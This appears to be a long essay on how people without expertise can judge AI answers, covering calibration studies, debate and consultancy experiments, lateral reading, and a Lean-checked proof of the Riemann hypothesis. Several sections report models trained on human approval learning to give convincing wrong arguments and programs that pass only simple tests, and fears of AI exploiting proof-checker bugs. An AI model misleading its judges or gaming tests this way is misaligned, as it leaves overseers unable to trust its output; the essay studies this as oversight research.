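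Models' stated confidence doesn't reliably match their accuracy. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes experiments in which four models, like the human participants, tended to overestimate how well they would do on tasks such as trivia questions. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six newer models on a narrow task, guessing authors' ages from their writing. In five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. For those five, a user who checked only the low-confidence answers would have found errors no better than by picking answers at random.

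Fluency and detail are reasonable signs of knowledge in human writing, because people usually struggle to write at length about a subject they don't know. A language model can write a wrong answer as easily as a right one, so its fluency can mislead readers just as the irrelevant equation did.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on incorrect ones. A source gives the reader something to check, and even an outsider can spot a contradiction. There is less evidence from law, but Shekar and colleagues mention an experiment on legal decisions in which human-like explanations did not raise trust much on their own but did when the advice was accurate.

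### Training models on human approval

Developers often train models on people's ratings, so models could learn to produce these misleading signs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If people approve of wrong answers that sound convincing, the model might learn to sound convincing.

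*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In the first, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

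After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their output, depending on the setting, although the output was hardly more accurate. Approval of wrong answers about the texts rose from 41% to 65% under one version of the training and from 47% to 70% under another. Approval of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%. In one version of the reading task, people's overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

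The trained model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which anyone could notice. In the programming task, training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available tests, because the students also wrote mostly simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote, and they were harder to read, so the students had to rely on those tests even more.

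The study became a standard example of how training can produce misleading AI, but its main claim about training is now doubtful. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), which re-examined the code, reports that the model in the reading task saw only the beginning of each text during training. That was not enough to determine the answer to about 87% of the questions. The model that supplied the reward didn't see the text at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

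When the researchers corrected these problems in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the original effect disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two settings. They did find that the training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that, in principle, training on approval can reward misleading answers.

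Wen and colleagues' findings about the judges hold despite these faults. People approved many more wrong answers when the arguments were better, whatever made them persuasive. The time limit probably contributed, since the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (some 3,700 words), which most people need around 15 minutes to read. The results therefore describe people who could have checked an answer but didn't have time, as is true of many users. They are poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading.

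### Experts checking an AI's ratings

Expertise doesn't remove the difficulty. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored the videos on their own, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the original, and 26 of these were suitable for analysis.

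The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They scored 0.77 on the measure of discrimination Steyvers and colleagues used, compared with about 0.6 for lay users. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Dong's experts had formed their own opinion first, knew the AI could be wrong, and were looking for large errors that they could verify from the video alone. Given these advantages, 44% is not very high.

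The experts also didn't often change their own scores. They revised 17% of them after seeing a correct AI score and 21% after seeing a planted error. They therefore avoided most of the errors but made little use of the AI when it was right. In a biology video, the narrator put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation in the first round, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI system pointed out the mistake. The experts specialized in teaching, and at least some of them were outsiders to biology.

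### When errors become rarer

About a quarter of the AI scores in Dong's analysis were planted errors. Better systems make fewer mistakes, which changes what a judge's suspicion is worth even if the judge is as good as before. Suppose a judge checks 10,000 outputs, and always rejects 44% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones:

| Wrong outputs | Wrong ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
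|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1,100 | 1,400 | 750 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 440 | 560 | 900 | 33% |
| 100 | 44 | 56 | 990 | 4% |

When the system is better, far fewer errors get through, which matters most to users, but the judge's objections become almost useless. With 100 wrong outputs, accepting everything would be right 99% of the time and following the judge about 90%. Steyvers and colleagues found a mild version of this with much weaker models. When participants overruled the model's answer to an exam question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

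Acting on a suspicion can still make sense. In the last row, the judge rejects 22 or 23 correct outputs for every error caught. That rate would be far too high for ratings of teaching videos, but reasonable for drug doses if a rejection only means a call to a pharmacist.

The remaining errors may also be harder to see. Dong's experts caught 55% of the planted errors that were four points off, 41% of those three points off and 29% of those two points off. At 29%, the judge in the last row would catch 29 errors and miss 71, while rejecting 990 correct outputs. The true rate may be even lower, because Dong and colleagues left out errors that required outside knowledge to spot, and those are probably the ones a fluent and consistent system will keep making. Debate between two AI systems is one attempt to make such errors easier for a lay judge to see.

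A good track record, which Goldman considered the outsider's best evidence, also becomes less informative. If a system is wrong once in every 100 answers, a user who checks 100 of them has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding no mistakes, and could then conclude that the system is never wrong.

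## Experiments with help for judges who lack expertise

The lay readers who accepted most of the inaccurate medical answers in Shekar's study had only the answers to judge by. They might have noticed more mistakes if someone who knew medicine had argued against each answer. Debate uses a second AI system to try to provide such an opponent for any question.

In the usual experiment, a question has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and two AI systems each have to defend one. In each round, both write their arguments at the same time, and each can reply to the other's argument in the next round. After about three rounds, the judge, who knows less than either system, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single system defends one answer, which is right half the time. The judge can question the consultant but doesn't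 know whether it is defending the right answer.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie. For example, a student checking a computer program may never think of the one input that makes it fail. If an opponent names the input, the student can run the program on it and see whether it fails. This works only if the opponent finds the flaw and the student can confirm it.

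True claims don't seem to be much more persuasive than false ones when no one argues the other side. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems argued for true or false claims in conversations with people. When people were unsure, the systems were equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth and so needed the least help.

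### Debates about a hidden text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison with debate. The debaters were people, most of them from a university debating team. They argued about science fiction stories that they could read and the judges couldn't, and they could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

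Debate's advantage over consultancy returned when the AI debaters were more persuasive. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question and had software pick the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

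These are large gains, but the judges hadn't read the text, and the debate showed them parts of it. Seeing the two most relevant passages of a story should help someone who hasn't read it, regardless of the arguments. Khan and colleagues say that their result is limited to cases where debaters can provide verified evidence. Without genuine quotations, the debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a different story, and the judge could not have checked.

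Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI models as judges, both with and without a text hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, most judges also did better with debate than on their own, but they did best when they could read the text themselves. On questions in mathematics, coding, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, debate gave little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Those questions are closer to the position of an outsider who has the whole paper but can't follow it.

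### Judges who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with people and no hidden text. They recruited about 690 people online and analysed the answers of 507 after exclusions. The five experiments covered ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for instance that humans had or had not managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, gave their confidence from 0 to 100, and chose again after a debate or a consultancy.

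Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and could use up to 100 words per turn. In one debate, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had paid for research and then decided such flights weren't viable. One debater pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Participants were not allowed to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

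Ninety-two people answered the same question before and after judging a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

The debate group started out below the 50% expected from guessing. The design made this likely, because Carro and colleagues wrote the false specific statements to fit the false general belief and balanced the sample so that about half the judges held that belief. Of the judges who held it, 20% chose the right specific statement at first, compared with 62% of the others. After the debate, the figures were 44% and 70%.

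The final 57.6% is 53 people out of 92. Coin flips would do at least that well about 9% of the time, so the final score alone doesn't show that judges with a debate beat guessing. The changes of mind are better evidence. If everyone had ignored their first answer and flipped a coin, about 27 of the 54 people who were wrong would have become right, and about 19 of the 38 who were right would have become wrong. Instead, the debate moved 19 people to the right answer, about a third of those who had been wrong, and moved only 4 away from it.

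In the consultancy group, where each person heard from one persuasive adviser, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 away from it, so accuracy did not improve. This is what one would expect if people tend to follow a consultant who is wrong half the time. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than after debate.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, but their separate experiment on this was too small to show whether it does. In it, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The 89 participants were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the people who answered the question they had seen debated. But 58.4%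 was not significantly better than guessing, and the difference between the two groups could plausibly have been 13 to 15 points in either direction.

### Groups of judges

Combining judges' votes produced the highest scores. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had judged debates into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met. With each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, which is clearly better than guessing.

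Most of this comes from having three judges. Across the three experiments that supplied the votes, about 59% of individual judges were right after the debate. If three such judges make independent mistakes, their majority is right

0.59³ + 3 × 0.59² × 0.41 = 0.63

or 63% of the time, and simple majority voting scored 62.5%. Weighting the votes by confidence gained only two more groups out of 72, so there is little evidence that the weighting matters. These groups also reused the votes of people in the other experiments, so they are not an independent confirmation that debate works.

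In another experiment, small groups discussed the question in a chat room for three to ten minutes after the debate, but their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%. For a panel of lay judges, collecting separate votes seems at least as good as holding a meeting, and it is cheaper.

Confident judges were more often right. Among people who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Khan and colleagues saw the same pattern, with 94% accuracy among judgements made with at least 75% confidence. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert.

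### Disputed claims about COVID-19

People may hold their beliefs more tightly when the subject is controversial. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The debaters and consultants were instances of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judges could ask them questions.

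Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. With consultancy, mainstream judges fell from 63% to 56%, while sceptics rose from 59% to 64%. Debate's final advantage over consultancy was therefore 15 points among mainstream judges and under 5 among sceptics, and the difference among sceptics was not statistically significant. All 896 judgements came from the same 68 people, so the evidence is weaker than the number of judgements might suggest.

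| Study with human judges | Right without help | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, hidden story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 51% (consultancy group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

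Debate beats consultancy each time, but consultancy is easy to beat. Rahman's judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong consultants, that gives an accuracy of about 60%. Ordinary AI systems are not wrong half the time, and someone who simply believed an adviser that was right on 90% of such claims would score 90%, well above the 70% that debate achieved. An early study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), found that people who just chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than either the assistant or the people alone.

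The case for debate is strongest when nobody knows how often the adviser is right, or when the adviser might be deliberately arguing for a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues tested something closer to normal use, where consultants defended the answer they would have chosen themselves. The AI judges mostly agreed with these consultants, whether they were right or wrong. When the consultants faced an opponent, the judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones.

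### When debate fails

Debate can fail because the side with the right answer argues badly. In 46% of the mistakes that Michael's judges made after debates, the person defending the right answer had missed an important argument or quotation. Weak arguments from the correct side were also the most common cause of error in Khan's human experiment. Better debaters should fail in these ways less often.

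Debate is less useful to a judge when neither side sees the flaw. Most debate experiments rule this out by giving one debater the right answer to defend. In practice, one AI system proposes an answer and another has to notice what is wrong with it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, set up debates of this kind on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic chose whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. When critics made mistakes, they usually endorsed a wrong solution rather than objecting to a right one.

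Suppose a critic notices 60% of the flawed answers, and a judge who can't find flaws alone accepts 80% of the valid objections. The judge then rejects 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the flawed answers. Even a perfect judge of objections could not reject more than 60%, because the critic doesn't object to the rest. Using two copies of the same model, as Carro and colleagues did, probably lowers this limit in real use, since a copy is likely to miss the same flaws. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI experts who disagree should work out the answer together instead of competing. But its test uses only questions on which the experts disagree from the start, so it excludes those where they share a mistake.

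A critic who sees the flaw still has to be better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In three, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. Debate made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 82% of those after a consultancy but only 31% of those after a debate. In the other debate verdicts, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

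Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and these judges were models. People might also stop checking when two apparent experts argue in front of them, though none of the experiments with human judges measured this.

Reading debates can even make a weak judge less accurate. In Carro's tests, the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48% after it read debates, so the strong debaters persuaded it to abandon many correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4 also seemed to get slightly worse, while GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Making three copies of a judge agree on a verdict lowered their accuracy further.

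### One objection, or a warning

Most of the benefit of a debate may come from its first objection. When Elasky and colleagues removed the replies, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening statement, the judges did just as well. A written critique is also much quicker to read than three rounds of argument. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work by Saunders and colleagues and by McAleese and colleagues, in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. But the critics sometimes invented problems, which leaves a reader who can't check an objection no better off than before and with one more claim to judge.

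An AI system could instead report its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's real confidence. But a warning, unlike a critique, doesn't identify what might be wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a medical experiment by Kim and colleagues on expressions of uncertainty, in which participants could also search the web. Searching reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people with the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it.

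### Leaving the page

Some people judge unfamiliar claims for a living. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites while thinking aloud.

In one task, Wineburg and McGrew gave fact-checkers, historians and students ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Both websites looked professional. The researchers scored each participant's conclusion from 0 (wrong) to 2 (specific and correct). For the College's site, the fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Every fact-checker called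 the Academy more reliable, many historians thought both sites were reliable, and most students preferred the College.

The historians and students tended to stay on the page and study it, giving weight to features like the logo and domain name. The fact-checkers left almost at once. One of them spent eight seconds on the College's site before searching for the organisation's name, and returned to the article a little over a minute later knowing who had written it and why. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading.

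The gap is striking, given that historians are trained to question their sources. But the study was small, and fact-checkers differ from historians in other ways besides this habit. Some may already have known about the College. Stanford News (2017) reports that the historians and students who did leave the page often searched badly, so the habit may also require skill. The task also suited the method, because the most important fact about the College's article was who had published it. Readers who can check the content have much less need to look up the source. Wineburg and McGrew mention research in which mathematicians deliberately ignored the author of a paper, since the name could only distract them from the argument.

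A chatbot's answer has no author whose reputation readers can rely on, so they have to check its individual claims. To test whether people do this, Yazan and colleagues gave 199 participants six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Many still accepted wrong answers. Some checked everything and others nothing, depending mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and hardly on the answer itself. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was friendlier.

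People who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but people who searched the web were not. Participants chose their own sources, so the first group may have been better at finding things out anyway. They were also paid only 10 pence per question, which gave them little reason to spend ten minutes checking. But other evidence suggests that searching can mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching for information about false or misleading news made people 18–22% more likely to believe it.

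Checking with an AI may weaken people's judgment when they later work without it. In a month-long study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 67 people were 21% more accurate at spotting false news with a chatbot's help but got worse at judging new items without it, according to Digital Watch's *MIT study warns of AI reliance in news verification*. MIT News reports that about a quarter of them felt they were improving while their performance fell.

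### Checking an answer in an unfamiliar field

Suppose a woman who has bought an old house asks a chatbot whether she can use acrylic paint on the lime plaster in her bedroom. The chatbot answers that she shouldn't, because acrylic paint traps moisture in lime plaster and a national heritage body found damp within five years in most walls painted this way. It recommends limewash instead. She knows nothing about plaster, and the answer sounds sensible to her.

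She could begin by splitting the answer into separate claims: how the paint behaves, what the heritage body found, and what the answer recommends. The answer also assumes, based on her question, that the walls are lime plaster. If each of these four had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance of all four being right would be only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. She could also see that the plaster is the first thing to check, because if the walls are ordinary gypsum, the rest of the answer doesn't matter. Neither the debate experiments nor Wineburg and McGrew's study tested this step, so the support for it is mostly common sense.

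Next she checks the source instead of rereading the answer for signs of quality. She looks up the heritage body, sees what other people say about it, and then finds its report. Suppose the organisation is respected and the chatbot summarised its report correctly, but the report is about outside walls in a wet climate, so the chatbot applied it to the wrong kind of wall. The evidence for this step is Wineburg and McGrew's comparison, which was about judging websites. Aslett's experiments give her a reason to look for the report itself and not settle for the first page that repeats the claim.

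Then she gives the question and the answer to an AI system from another company, and asks whether it agrees and what the best objection would be. Asking the first chatbot to defend its answer would be less useful. In Elasky's programming tests, a second advocate for the proposer's side was not a substitute for a critic. If the other system replies that some modern paints also let moisture through, so limewash isn't her only option, she can check that claim on a manufacturer's data sheet.

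This step has the most experimental support, from Carro's and Rahman's human judges. However, those judges read full debates, and the evidence that one objection is enough comes from AI judges. She should believe an objection only as far as she can check it, because a system asked for objections will usually produce one. If the second system agrees with the first, that may mean little, because both may have learned from the same websites. In that case, the second system adds no evidence, like Goldman's second expert who repeats the first.

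Last, she writes down where each claim stands:

| Claim | What she found | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Acrylic paint traps moisture in lime plaster | The report and both AI systems agree, perhaps from the same source | Probably right |
| Most walls painted this way were damp within five years | True of outside walls in a wet climate | May not apply to a bedroom |
| Limewash is what she should use | Some other paints also let moisture through | One option among several |
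| Her walls are lime plaster | Nothing | Unchecked |

None of these experiments tested whether keeping such a list helps. The reason to keep one is that Carro's consultancy judges became much more confident without becoming more accurate, and after an hour of reading about plaster she may feel that she has checked everything. The list shows that she hasn't checked the assumption the rest depends on. A plasterer who looks at the bedroom wall can tell her what it is made of, which neither chatbot can do.

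## Judging research produced by AI

The woman with the plaster wall could ask a plasterer, who would know more about it than either chatbot. There may be no such expert to ask about research produced by AI, because a system can now produce results that no expert has worked through. The best-documented cases all come from 2026. Each is a single event or a small test, so it can show that a way of judging has worked or failed, but not how often it would do so.

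### A proof that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI system. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge therefore published only a formal proof, about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it once at ten seconds a line would take one person about 24 years of full-time work. The volunteers and developers behind Lean certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

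Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, while a human reviewer may have time for only a sample. The kernel uses no knowledge of number theory, and it works as well on the last line as on the first.

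Anyone with a large enough computer can therefore repeat the check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes doing so on servers at the University of Waterloo. Lean compiled all 175,187 files without errors, and its kernel accepted every one. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records similar results from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the fastest checker took three and a quarter minutes.

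### What people still had to judge

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published a guide to such claims, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It lists four questions to ask about Lean code, especially code written by an AI system: whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four. Only a person can decide whether a formal statement means what mathematicians mean, though a computer can check whether the code compiles.

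In words, the formal statement is that if the zeta function equals zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. This statement takes one line of code and was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had carefully reviewed it. Alpöge's release also proved four related theorems. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines for all five statements, so an expert needed to read only about twenty lines instead of 17 million.

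Even a twenty-line formal statement can contain a mistake. Buzzard gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That error would do little harm, because no proof of a false statement should pass Lean's kernel. A true statement that is weaker than its author intended is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of it.

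*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) recounts another near miss, this one in a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so the paper's construction assigns one there, about −0.977. Loeffler forgot to exclude s = 1 from the first version of the statement. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers, and someone could have "disproved" the hypothesis in a few lines. The value isn't 0, so the mistake had no effect. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, caught it by reading.

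Most theorems are harder to state formally. Buzzard reports that a draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions matter, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. When OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but an outsider who sees that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume so, and for that reader the code is only an indirect sign of quality.

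People also have to decide which assumptions to allow. Every proof starts from axioms, and a Lean file can add new ones, so somebody could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then prove it in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Rubinstein and Sutherland both found only the three standard ones. These cover when two statements count as equal, how to group equivalent objects, and the ability to pick an element from any nonempty collection. Mathematicians have long accepted these axioms by convention, and no program can settle whether to allow them.

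A very long library could also hide a changed definition that gives a familiar name a different meaning. To rule this out, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves this statement.

The proof checker may also be faulty. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, after AI systems became good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI system told to prove a theorem would exploit a bug instead. Breitner had seen no system do this unless somebody asked it to. The usual precaution is to run several checkers. As with Goldman's experts, their agreement is weaker evidence if they share a mistake, for instance about Lean's underlying logic.

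Breitner therefore built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is sound. Mathematicians already relied on set theory. Something still had to check con-leche's proof, so people still have to trust something, but it is small and many people can examine it.

Even the output of a checker needs some interpretation. In Sutherland's tests, older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Another checker reached its step limit on five files, which passed once he raised it. He had to know enough about the software to see that neither result was a rejection of the proof.

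### Correctness, importance and understanding

The certificate covers only correctness. Mathematicians had agreed for generations that the Riemann hypothesis was important, so nobody needed to judge its importance. If an AI system proved a theorem that nobody had thought of before, the kernel would also accept the proof, but an evaluator would still have to decide whether the theorem was important.

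Understanding the proof has taken longer. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines of code. At ten seconds a line, a determined person could read it in about five weeks of full-time work, but might still not see why it works.

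The difference had already caused a public dispute. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September 2026, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but objected to companies treating such problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would simplify until it could go into a textbook. The medallists feared that a rush of true-or-false answers would leave no time for this work.

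Their argument resembles the one about fluent prose, which became a weaker sign of knowledge once language models could write it. Solving a problem used to be good evidence of understanding because people could hardly do it without gaining some. The declaration includes no data on how much understanding AI proofs bring. The Riemann proof, which came two months later, is a hard test for it. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, so he presumably understood a good deal of the approach.

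In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind (not the philosopher who wrote about cognitive islands), disagreed with the medallists. He pointed out that mathematicians have changed their idea of a valid proof before. The classification of finite simple groups took decades and thousands of pages, more than any one person could absorb, and AI proofs might likewise need many people to interpret them. The precedent is fair, but the people who wrote those pages could explain their own parts, whereas much of the interpretation of an AI proof begins after it is finished. We will learn from the Riemann proof how long that takes, and Rubinstein's thirteen unproved claims are one rough way to measure progress.

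### Research with a score

Most research has no kernel, but some has a numerical test that does part of the same job. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults of language models to reduce, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An agent worked on one fault at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and used the scores on public benchmarks to decide what to try next. Chen and colleagues measured success as

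share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

so a method that raises a score from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes half the gap. The best methods substantially reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the models' general ability. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

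An evaluator who couldn't have invented any of these methods can still read the scores. But as with a formal statement, somebody has to judge whether a benchmark for deception really measures deception. A model might learn to pass the test and go on deceiving people in other ways. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by trying the methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, on longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over. This is good evidence about these ten faults, but the researchers chose them because they were already measurable. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary of the same work, acknowledges that the success of alignment research in general is enormously hard to measure.

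AI systems have also done well at choosing experiments when someone else has set the problem and decided how to score it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks by measuring how much computing each needed to reach a given score. The best model was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, but the size of this advantage is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

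### Research without one

Judging which problem deserves attention is much harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude write the proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. On the final test of 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

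Sixty per cent of 92 pairs is 55, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. This was also the best result among several models, so it is weak evidence of any ability.

Human agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower than 77%, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the researchers felt strongly after a discussion in which they could persuade one another. The test also has no ground truth beyond the experts' opinion. A model that disagrees with them could be right, although a score near 50% looks more like guessing than a consistent rival view.

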